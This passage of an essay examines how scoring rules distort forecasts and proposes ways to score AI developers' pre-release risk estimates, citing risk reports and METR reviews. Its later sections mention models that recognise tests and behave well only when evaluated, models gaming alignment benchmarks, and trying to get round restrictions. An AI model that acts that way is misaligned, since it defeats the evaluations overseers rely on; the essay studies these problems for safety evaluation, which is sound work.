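| 10% (her true belief) | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 74% | 0.026 | 0.019 |

The last column uses the remedy Sempere and Lawsen propose, which is the same as Metaculus's. It reduces the weight of the first two weeks to 2/52 whatever happens, so honest forecasting earns the better score again.

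Sempere and Lawsen report that forecasts started out too high on a question on the site about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. They doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately. Forecasters may have learned the habit from their scores, or those whose habits already suited the rule may have ranked highest. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the flaw and had reported it to the sponsor of the original intelligence tournament, but that other participants had voted against fixing it. The company's private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

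The flaw could also have made extremizing, one of the tournament's best-known techniques, look better than it was. The Good Judgment Project used it to push combined forecasts towards 0 or 100%. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance after that, the flawed rule rewards a forecast of 75% rather than 60%. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on the tournament's findings was small.

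Truncation has a drawback for decision makers. If an event happens on day 5 of a year-long question, the forecasts for that question keep about 1.4% of their normal weight, even though a warning may have been useful only during those five days. Truncation also confuses forecasters, and Metaculus has an FAQ entry for people who wonder why they were right but got a small score. An organiser who cares about sudden events can give the early days of every question more weight from the start.

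Even fixed weights can distort reports if they concentrate a contest on a few questions, because the best way to win a prize may differ from the best way to earn a high average score. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions, about 30 players and prizes for the top three. A player who knew the true distribution for every question won a prize 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 16.2% of the time by distorting one answer. With about ten questions or more, distorting one answer gained much less. A contest with 100 questions could have the same problem if five of them carried nearly all the weight.

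### Judging forecasts after a disaster

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened, because decision makers care most about those, rewards forecasters for overstating risk. Suppose that 100 regions each have a 10% risk of a flood, and ten of them flood. One forecaster gave every region 10% and another gave every region 90%. On the ten floods, the 90% forecaster has a Brier score of 0.01 and the 10% forecaster has 0.81 (lower is better). On all 100 regions, the 90% forecaster has 0.73 and the 10% forecaster has 0.09. Ignoring the regions that did not flood sets *w*₀ to zero, so anyone who thinks a flood is possible gets the best expected score by reporting 100%.

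Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues describe in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) how often the public judges forecasters this way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists who had predicted it became known for superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

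Lerch and colleagues show with a simulation that even the best possible forecaster loses under this kind of judgment. Each outcome is a number, such as a river level, and is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can predict and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. An "extremist" knows everything the best forecaster knows but always adds 2.5 to the forecast, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

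| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores better on the highest outcomes because those outcomes are partly bad luck. When the outcome is 2, the best possible forecast was 0.67 on average and the extremist's was 3.17, which is closer to 2. The effect disappears when the predictable part of the outcome is large enough, because then the best forecaster can predict the extremes. The effect is strongest for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and financial crises.

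Weights that depend on the outcome can't avoid the dilemma, however they are chosen. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) that multiplying a proper score by such a weight makes it improper. The best report is then the forecaster's true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled. This extends the formula at the start of this section to any number of possible outcomes.

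The weight can safely go on thresholds instead. To emphasise floods, an evaluator can score the stated probability that the river will pass a dangerous level, and do so every day, including the dry days when it doesn't. For a forecast that gives a probability *F*(*z*) that the outcome will be *z* or lower, the score is

∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

where **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome *y* was *z* or lower and 0 otherwise. This adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, and *w*(*z*) can be large for dangerous levels and zero for the rest. Under this rule the extremist came last in the simulation, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecaster.

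However, the forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution scored 0.019, almost as good as the best. Giving rare events more weight doesn't create more evidence about them. In their first experiments, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were no better than an ordinary log score at detecting the more accurate of two forecasts. Evaluators have reason to weight dangerous levels because errors there do more harm, but they shouldn't expect the weighting to identify the better forecaster sooner.

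Evaluators can still check how a forecaster does on extremes if they sort the cases by forecast. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses the example of a supermarket that predicts sales for each of 10,000 items. Every item that sold nothing that day was over-forecast, because any sensible sales forecast is above zero, so the manager can't judge the forecasts from those items alone. She should take all the items with a forecast of about five sales and check whether they sold five on average. Similarly, someone deciding whether to trust a 10% risk of war should look at all the 10% forecasts, including those easily forgotten because no war followed.

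### Forecasters who want their reward soon

A forecaster's impatience can also make the weights depend on the outcome. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell who was answering a question about a US antitrust lawsuit against large technology companies. He said that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, while a No would probably take five years, by which time he wouldn't care.

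Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out what such a person should report. Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match. She can win the match in game 2 or game 3, but she can lose it only in game 3. A forecaster believes that Alice has a 0.5 chance of winning overall, including a 0.2 chance of winning in game 2. She receives her reward, which falls as her Brier score rises, as soon as the match is over. Her discount rate is 0.5, so a reward after game 2 is worth 1.5 times as much to her as the same reward after game 3. If she reports *G*, she wants to minimise

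0.2 × 1.5 × (1 − *G*)² + 0.3 × (1 − *G*)² + 0.5 × *G*² = 0.6(1 − *G*)² + 0.5*G*²

The minimum is at *G* = 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.545. In general, for a true belief *q*, a chance *e* of an early win and a discount rate *r*, the best report is

*G* = (*q* + *er*) / (1 + *er*)

The distortion disappears if she is patient (*r* = 0) or if the event can't happen early (*e* = 0). It reverses if the question is whether Alice's opponent will win, because any early result would be a loss for him.

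Hoga and Lehmann extend the result to forecasts of when something will happen, where the distortion can be large for distant questions. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years. An honest forecaster gives it a 50% chance of happening within five years. By their formula, a forecaster who discounts future rewards by 10% a year does best by reporting 62%.

Hoga and Lehmann then looked for the effect on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question resolves. Truncation doesn't remove this incentive, because the points still arrive sooner when an event happens early. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, with 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened. To avoid the surprisingly-early bias, they used only questions whose deadlines had passed. They analysed 202 forecasters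 who had answered at least 40 questions of each type.

When these forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if its date was fixed and 17.1% of the time if it could happen early. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's answers on the two types of question and balanced the topics. In the fitted model, an event that happens 30% of the time gets an average forecast of 32.9% if its date is fixed and 36.4% if it can happen early.

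The pattern is clear, but impatience may not be the main cause. By the formula at the start of this section, impatience would explain the gap between 23.2% and 17.1% only if forecasters gave their score about 1.5 times as much weight when the event happens as when it doesn't. That would be a very steep discount, since half of the forecasts looked less than 118 days ahead. People may simply expect too much change. Hoga and Lehmann argue against a mental bias of this kind because forecasts were too low on a limited set of reversed questions, where only a No could come early. But people who expect too much change would make that error too, because they would overrate the chance that a leader falls and so underrate the chance that he stays.

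A decision maker should be wary of forecasts that a sudden event will happen by some deadline. As a remedy, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and to withhold every reward until then. They admit that this doesn't control informal rewards, such as the fame a pundit gains as soon as a prediction comes true, even if that is before the fixed date.

### When the forecast triggers the decision

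So far the forecasts have not affected what anyone did. But a score weighted by decisions will often give the most weight to the forecasts that made somebody act, which are usually the highest ones.

If forecasts contain random errors, the highest ones tend to be too high. Suppose half of a set of events have a true probability of 10% and half have 30%, and a forecaster is equally likely to be ten percentage points too high or too low. Her forecasts are right on average, but when she says 40%, the true probability is 30%. If people act only on forecasts above 35%, an evaluator who studies only the cases where they acted will conclude that she always exaggerates. The same thing happens when a forecast for a single event is updated over time, because its error is likely to be upward on the day it first crosses a threshold. A calibrated forecaster's forecasts wouldn't show this bias.

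Scoring only the forecasts that led to action also gives forecasters a reason to understate risks. Suppose that people act above 20% and a forecaster believes the risk is 25%. If she says so, her expected Brier score is 0.1875. If she says 19%, nobody acts or scores her forecast, so she receives no penalty. To remove this incentive, an evaluator has to score forecasts on both sides of the threshold.

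Decisions don't affect whether it rains or a hurricane arrives. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that in such cases an evaluator can score even a recommendation, by working out how well the recommended action would have turned out, whether or not the decision maker took it. The method fails when the decision maker always follows the advice and sees only the result of the action she chose.

### The show that never aired

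Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give the example of a television network that must choose between two new shows for one slot. The network will never find out how many people would have watched the show it rejects.

Suppose a TV network asks an adviser how likely each of two shows is to reach ten million viewers. It airs the show with the higher forecast and pays her according to her Brier score for that show, with lower scores earning more. She believes that show A has a 0.6 chance and show B has a 0.02 chance. If she reports both honestly, A airs and her expected score is 0.24. If she instead reports 0.01 for A, B airs and her expected score is about 0.02. The network then airs the show she thinks is far less likely to succeed, and her false forecast for A is never tested. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives a similar example,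 in which an adviser recommends an action with a bad but certain result over a good action with an uncertain one.

A decision scoring rule is a rule for paying an adviser whose forecast determines the choice. Othman and Sandholm, who began this line of work in 2010, found one that works for the network. The adviser receives 2*p* − *p*² if the chosen show succeeds and −*p*² if it fails, which equals a bonus of 1 for a success minus her Brier score. An honest adviser expects *p*², which is 0.36 for show A and 0.0004 for show B, so she now wants the better show to air.

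She still has no reason to forecast carefully for the show that won't air. She could report a 0.5 chance for B instead of 0.02 without changing the choice or her pay. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can be strictly proper if the decision maker always picks an action by a fixed rule. The network can learn which show is better and how good it is, but it can't count on learning how much worse the other one is.

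Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. Suppose a company offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if a project succeeds, at prices that rise from 1 cent for the first to $1 for the last. An adviser who thinks the project has a 60% chance of success buys about 60 shares and expects a profit of about $18. The number she buys reveals her belief, but owning the shares makes her want the project to succeed.

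The shares have to track the decision maker's overall gain, which limits what the decision maker can learn. The rule can't also reward an adviser for stating the probability of one particular outcome, such as a fatal accident, because the adviser would then be tempted to recommend actions whose results are easy to predict. Advisers also can't be allowed to bet against the project, since they could then profit by recommending a bad one.

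### Decision markets and the need for chance

A decision market is meant to combine many people's knowledge about what each action would lead to. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes it, traders forecast the outcome of each possible action separately, and a decision rule turns their forecasts into a choice. The simplest rule picks the action with the highest forecast chance of success. The market then pays out on the chosen action and cancels trades on the others.

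Othman and Sandholm found a flaw in this design, and Chen and Kash retell their example. The market gives action 1 a 0.8 chance of success and action 2 a 0.3 chance. A trader believes the true chances are 0.8 and 0.75.

| Trader's new forecast for action 2 | Action chosen | Her expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (her true belief) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 2 | 0.20 |

If she corrects the price honestly, action 1 goes ahead and the market cancels her trade. She is paid for what she knows only if she gets action 2 chosen, although it is worse. Her expected profit is then the improvement in the expected Brier score, (0.3 − 0.75)² − (0.81 − 0.75)². The bonus for success doesn't change this, because a market pays each trader the difference between her score and the previous trader's, and the bonus is in both scores. No one has a reason to correct the price of 0.81, because action 1 would then go ahead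 and the market would cancel the correction too.

Choosing partly at random solves the problem. In Chen and colleagues' method, the decision maker gives every action at least a small chance of being chosen and divides each score by the chance that the chosen action had. Suppose action 1 has a 95% chance of being chosen and action 2 has 5%. The trader's forecast for action 2 is then scored only 5% of the time, but its score is multiplied by 20, so her expected profit is the same as if action 2 were certain to be chosen. She can expect 0.2025 if she reports her honest forecast of 0.75 and 0.1989 if she reports 0.81, so she does better by reporting honestly.

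The division is essential. Chen and Kash describe a market that omits it and picks actions at random, in proportion to their forecast chances. Even when the prices are exactly right, at 0.8 and 0.7, a trader who knows this gains by changing both to 0.75, so the decision maker can no longer tell which action is better.

### When chance is too dangerous

Choosing at random does little harm when the options are about equally good. In the market example, a 5% chance of taking action 2 lowers the overall chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point. Random choice is unacceptable when one of the options could be catastrophic. A city that used this method for evacuations would have to ignore some sound warnings on purpose. If staying would kill 1,000 people, ignoring one warning in 100 would kill an average of ten people per warning.

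Making the random choice rarer reduces the harm but makes the payments more variable. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of being selected, the decision maker must multiply the score by a million when it is. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities expose her to large worst-case losses. She must also carry out the bad option when chance selects it. If traders expect her to back out, they will treat that option as rejected, and the original incentive to lie returns. The same problem arises for an AI model that its developer withholds as too dangerous, since nobody would release it one time in 100 to preserve forecasters' incentive to be honest.

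The paper's alternative is to score forecasts of a proxy, which people can observe whichever action is chosen. A network could show both pilots to a test audience, ask forecasters to predict that audience's ratings, and then air the better one without any random choice. This works only as well as the proxy predicts the outcome the network cares about, and a test audience may like a show that few people would watch at home.

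*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more advisers compete. Their scores sum to zero, so with two advisers each one gains what the other loses. The decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and picks the action whose forecast is best. Suppose both advisers know that the true chance of a good outcome is 0.8 for action 1 and 0.75 for action 2. If one adviser reports 0.81 for action 2, the decision maker chooses it, but the other adviser's honest 0.75 scores better, so the adviser who lied loses. If one adviser understates the chance for action 1, the decision maker still chooses it because the other honestly reports 0.8. The paper proves that in equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action, without any randomness.

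The protection depends on how well informed the rivals are. If the second adviser believed that action 2 had only a 0.3 chance, the first could again profit by reporting 0.81. The protection would also fail if the advisers colluded.

All of these rules assume that advisers care only about their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who have a stake in the decision itself, such as an engineer asked to compare her own design with a colleague's. A proper score may be far too small to outweigh her gain from having her design built, so the decision maker also has to compensate for that interest.

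### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can look wrong because people act on it. Suppose an outbreak has a 60% chance of becoming an epidemic if the health ministry does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and the ministry acts on any forecast above 30%. Forecasts above 30% then lower the chance to 10%, and all other forecasts leave it at 60%, so no forecast the ministry reads can match the resulting chance.

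If the forecaster says 60%, the ministry acts, and no epidemic follows, her Brier score is 0.36. A rival who said 10%, and whom the ministry ignored, scores 0.01. A decision-weighted score penalizes her more than a time average would, because it gives the most weight to the forecast that changed the outcome. She gets the best expected score by saying 31%, just enough to make the ministry act. The ministry would then make the right decision but badly underestimate the danger.

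Sometimes an accurate forecast does exist. If the ministry's response grows steadily with the forecast, so that a forecast of *p* brings the chance of an epidemic to 0.6 − 0.5*p*, then a forecast of 0.4 results in a 0.4 chance of an epidemic. Researchers call this a performative fixed point, and *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists it among the known remedies, citing 2023 work by Oesterheld and colleagues. But even here, a forecast of 0.425 has a slightly better expected Brier score, 0.239 instead of 0.240, because a stronger warning makes an epidemic less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

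A preference for predictable outcomes can cause serious harm. Suppose a weak bank has a 20% chance of failing, but a forecast above 50% would start a run that raises the chance to 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% would both be accurate once published. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should publish the 95% forecast, even though it would start the run. Accuracy and good results can also conflict in less dramatic cases. Sempere and Lawsen remark that different forecasts about Ebola may provoke different responses, and that the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate.

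One way round this is to score forecasts that the decision maker never sees, as some hospitals did when they tested a sepsis model without showing staff its predictions. This prevents the forecast from changing the outcome, but also from helping anyone. Another is to ask for two forecasts, one for each response. The health forecaster can then say 60% if the ministry does nothing and 10% if it acts, and both numbers stay accurate whatever it decides. But only the forecast for the chosen response can be checked against what happens, so if the ministry acts because of the 60% forecast, nobody can check whether that forecast was right.

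## How can risk estimates behind AI release decisions be scored?

A release gate is a point at which a developer or government decides whether an AI model may move to wider use. They have to rely on the estimate of the model's dangers available at the time. Hurricanes and sepsis are common enough for researchers to test the warnings available when people had to act, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to test these estimates against.

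### Gates without percentages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages for a model, which must pass a review before moving from one to the next. During research, the model stays in a sealed-off computing environment. Staff then use it internally under close monitoring, and finally it is released to customers. In September, the company had proposed an earlier checkpoint in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

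A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Participating developers may therefore need their risk estimates a month before public release.

People disagree about how firmly these gates bind a developer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists objections from the critic Nathan Calvin, including that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with regulation has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. The company does have a review process before internal deployment, which it describes in its risk report.

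An outsider can score an estimate only if it is a probability or something close to one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and from loss of control, but it expresses the results as three capability tiers. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Preset test scores indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

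Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its claims in words. It describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning that a model has harmful aims across many situations without anyone noticing, as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If such a model would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it, a reader who takes the two phrases to mean 5% and 60% would estimate a 2% chance of catastrophe (0.05 × 0.4). Another reader who takes them to mean 1% and 75% would estimate 0.25% (0.01 × 0.25). If both have an action threshold of 1%, the first would block the model and the second would release it.

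Changes in wording are just as hard to interpret. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company rated the risk from misalignment as low. The risk may have doubled or risen tenfold, or the company may have become less sure. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify.

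### Right answers from weak evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

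The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Scoring only the conclusion would miss these doubts. A "low" rating, even a correct one, is weak evidence if the method would have given a dangerous model the same rating. The reason for the agreement is also temporary, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

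METR had reached a similar verdict about Anthropic's February report. That report concluded that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed in May because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

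The people who decided in February didn't have that evidence. Their estimate can be scored against later events, but whether it was justified depends on what they knew at the time. A good record would therefore keep both the estimate and the reasons for it.

The public wording of an estimate can also hide how close it is to a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2. It thought the true figure was more likely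 to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

Suppose the error in such an estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. A central estimate of 1.97 would then leave a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. The words "not yet" could describe that estimate or one that left a 1% chance.

### Capability judgments that came due

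In 2026 at least three of the developers' judgments about dangerous capabilities received a follow-up within months.

| Judgment | Date | Follow-up | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks | 18 August | OpenAI believes that it does | 1 September |
| Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | February | METR agrees, because of later evidence | May |
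| AI speeds up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of 2 | August | METR finds it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold | November |

None of these judgments came with a public probability or predicted when a model would reach a given capability, so they can't show how accurate the developers are.

OpenAI's August warning about Astra is hard to score because it gave no probability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that the model may reach the threshold. A model at that level can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model had reached the threshold. If that judgment is correct, the August warning gets a Brier score of 0.09 if "may" meant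 70% and 0.49 if it meant 30%, where lower is better. Even without a number, the warning could have been useful, since it gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its safeguards before it was sure.

OpenAI also settled the question itself, and it is hard to score forecasts against a developer's own rating. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. That is a sensible precaution, but recording every such rating as a "Yes" would reward forecasters for predicting the company's caution as well as the model's abilities.

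### Why catastrophes can't be the scored event

The most direct test would compare the estimated chance of catastrophe with how often catastrophes happen. Suppose the true risk at each gate is *q*, one estimate is exactly right and a rival estimate is *q*′. By the formulas used earlier for comparing two forecasters, the average difference in their Brier scores equals two standard errors when the number of independent decisions is

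*n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*) / (*q* − *q*′)²

For a true risk of 3% and a rival estimate of 1%, this is 16 × 0.0291 / 0.0004, or about 1,160.

| True risk | Rival estimate | Decisions needed | Catastrophes expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 84 | 25 |
| 3% | 1% | 1,164 | 35 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 11,964 | 36 |

If ten developers each made ten gate decisions a year, collecting 1,160 decisions would take almost 12 years. The more serious obstacle is that about 35 catastrophes (last column) would have to happen before the scores separated the two estimates. The log score would require fewer of both, but still about 840 decisions and 25 catastrophes.

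Until the first catastrophe, the lower of two risk estimates always scores better. After an uneventful release, a 1% estimate gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 3% estimate gets 0.0009, where lower is better. One catastrophe would erase the advantage the 1% estimate had gained over 49 uneventful releases. A developer scored this way could look better for years by understating the danger.

A short record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about which estimate is right. Ten releases would all pass without a catastrophe 74% of the time if the risk were 3% per release, and 90% of the time if it were 1%. Such a record therefore shifts the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2.

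### A record that could be scored

The scored events need to resolve within months and be common enough to count. No developer currently keeps the record proposed below, although several of its parts already exist.

Before each gate decision, the developer would write down its estimates and the reasons for them and give a dated copy to an outside evaluator. The developer could publish corrections later, but the evaluator would score the original, because risk reports change. For example, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to become more like the later one.

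The estimates would include probabilities for a set of linked questions, which test parts of the argument that the model is safe enough.

| Question | When and how it resolves | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Will outside testers get past the safeguards on a preset list of harmful requests? | An evaluator's test within 90 days | The strength of the safeguards |
| Will a repeat test with better tools put the model in a higher risk tier? | The same test, 90 days later | Whether the first test missed a capability |
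| Will the model try to get round its restrictions more often than a stated rate? | Logs from 90 days of staff use | Whether alignment tests predict behaviour |
| Will the model be involved in a safety incident that the law requires the developer to report? | An evaluator's check after six months | Whether serious problems occur in use |

The second question is a natural one because OpenAI already treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. For the third question, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulations of deployment and monitoring of real internal use. A simulation gives an expected rate of bad behaviour, and monitoring shows how accurate that estimate was.

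Under its governance framework, OpenAI documents its reasons for accepting a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. Each condition could become a forecasting question with a deadline and a probability, such as whether a freely available tool will defeat a particular safeguard by June.

The developer would also state how each answer would change its estimate of catastrophe. Suppose it puts the risk at 3% and the chance of a safeguard failure at 20%. It might say that the risk would be 9% after a failure and 1.5% otherwise, which is consistent because 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 3%. If the safeguards then fail and the developer still says 3%, it has to explain why. An evaluator could apply Regnier's revision tests to these estimates across many models, without waiting for a catastrophe.

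Weights and thresholds need to be set at the same time as the estimates. Suppose that delaying release to strengthen the safeguards would mean a loss of 1, while a failure after release would mean a loss of 10. If strengthening them would prevent the failure, the developer's threshold for the first question is 10%. An evaluator could announce a score that averages over thresholds from 5% to 20%, to allow for disagreement about the size of the losses.

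Scores on these questions would become informative far sooner than scores on catastrophes. As in the earlier comparison of 70% with 60%, telling a correct estimate of 30% from one of 20% takes about 340 independent questions. Suppose that five developers each take four models a year through three gates, with ten questions at each gate. That makes 600 questions a year, but they aren't independent, because one weak safeguard can affect several answers. A set of *m* score differences with a correlation of *r* between them is equivalent to about *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the ten questions at each gate have a correlation of 0.3, the 600 count as 162, and collecting enough of them takes about two years. If the correlation extends to all 30 questions about a model, they count as only 62, and it takes more than five years. Scoring a single developer would take several times longer.

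The evidence behind an estimate can also become less reliable over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated material, such as patents and medical papers. Older evaluations were worse at predicting a model's performance on newer material. On a coding benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the evaluation's age rose from one month to 12. The paper covered ordinary tasks, and dangerous capabilities may change at a different rate. But if a developer reuses a test from an earlier decision, the record should give the test's date, and an estimate for a model that stays in use should have an expiry date.

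### Would the numbers mean anything?

A risk estimate as specific as 3% can imply knowledge that nobody has. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months.

This objection is strong against the estimate of catastrophe, because no feasible record could confirm that estimate. A developer could reasonably give a range for it, such as 1% to 5%, as long as it also says which side of its action threshold it thinks the risk is on. The objection is weaker against the linked questions, because their errors can be detected. If a developer says safeguards will fail 20% of the time and they fail 40% of the time, the error will eventually show up in the record. Words such as "unlikely" hide the uncertainty without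 reducing it and make the error harder to find.

### Choosing and settling the questions

A developer that chose its own questions could improve its Brier score by picking ones with obvious answers, as forecasters on public platforms can. The evaluator should choose the questions, require developers to answer all of them, and compare each developer's score with the score of a reference forecast on the same questions. The reference forecast could be how often the event occurred at earlier release decisions.

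The evaluator also has to write the questions before anything goes wrong. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of one set of forecasting questions, which other researchers had generated from news reports after the event, were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One example was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Questions about an AI incident would have the same fault if they were written afterward, and a developer could fairly complain that nobody had thought to ask them before the incident.

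Forecasters can gamble when questions are related. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who guesses the winner of an even election and then answers every question about the following year's politics as if the guess were certain. Suppose ten questions about a model all depend on whether one safeguard holds, and that it has a 50% chance of holding. An honest developer says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A developer that says the safeguard is certain to hold scores a perfect 0 half the time and 1 the other half. This developer's average of 0.5 is worse, but it is much more likely to have the best record in a given year. Regulators and customers should therefore avoid rewarding whichever developer comes first.

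Developers can also influence the outcomes used to score their forecasts. A company that has forecast few incidents has a reason not to look hard for them, so someone independent needs to run the tests and check the logs. A company could also forecast that a safeguard will probably fail and then fix the weakness. The fix is a good result but would make the forecast look wrong, so the evaluator can keep a copy of the original safeguards and test those.

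The same approach helps when a developer blocks a release. Nobody will see what the model would have done in public, but evaluators can still test the model and its safeguards, so two of the four questions in the table resolve. The question about staff use also resolves if the developer's staff used the model.

Some of the access this requires now exists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

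The first results show how confidentiality can limit outside checks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A list of probabilities and outcomes would reveal much less about how a company builds its models, so it should be easier to publish. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A question that depended on such evidence would be hard to settle even with full access, unless the evaluator had written down beforehand what would count as a Yes.

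### A model that passes every test

Accurate forecasts on linked questions are reassuring only if the outcomes would be different for dangerous models than for safe ones. Suppose a new model has a 3% chance of being dangerous, and a set of tests flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.7%. But if dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests flag only 10% of them, a pass leaves the chance at 3%. A developer that forecast a pass would get the same good score in both cases.

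Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation in its August report that models may recognise that they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. OpenAI discusses the same possibility in its account of how it measures alignment. Cotra writes that good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game the benchmarks.

Evaluators could measure the 80% directly by giving a testing team a mixture of ordinary models and models deliberately trained to misbehave. The team would estimate the probability that each model was faulty. The evaluators would already know the answers, so they could score the estimates immediately, and they could repeat the exercise often enough for the score to be useful. Anthropic already draws on its experience with adversarially designed training when it argues that hidden misalignment is unlikely, and OpenAI uses adversarial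 audits to test its alignment methods. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

Linked questions can't fully make up for the lack of catastrophes to score estimates against. A developer with an excellent record on those questions has shown that it understands its safeguards and tests, which is a reason to take its estimate of catastrophic risk more seriously, but a risk it puts at 1% could still be 3%.

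### Estimates written by AI

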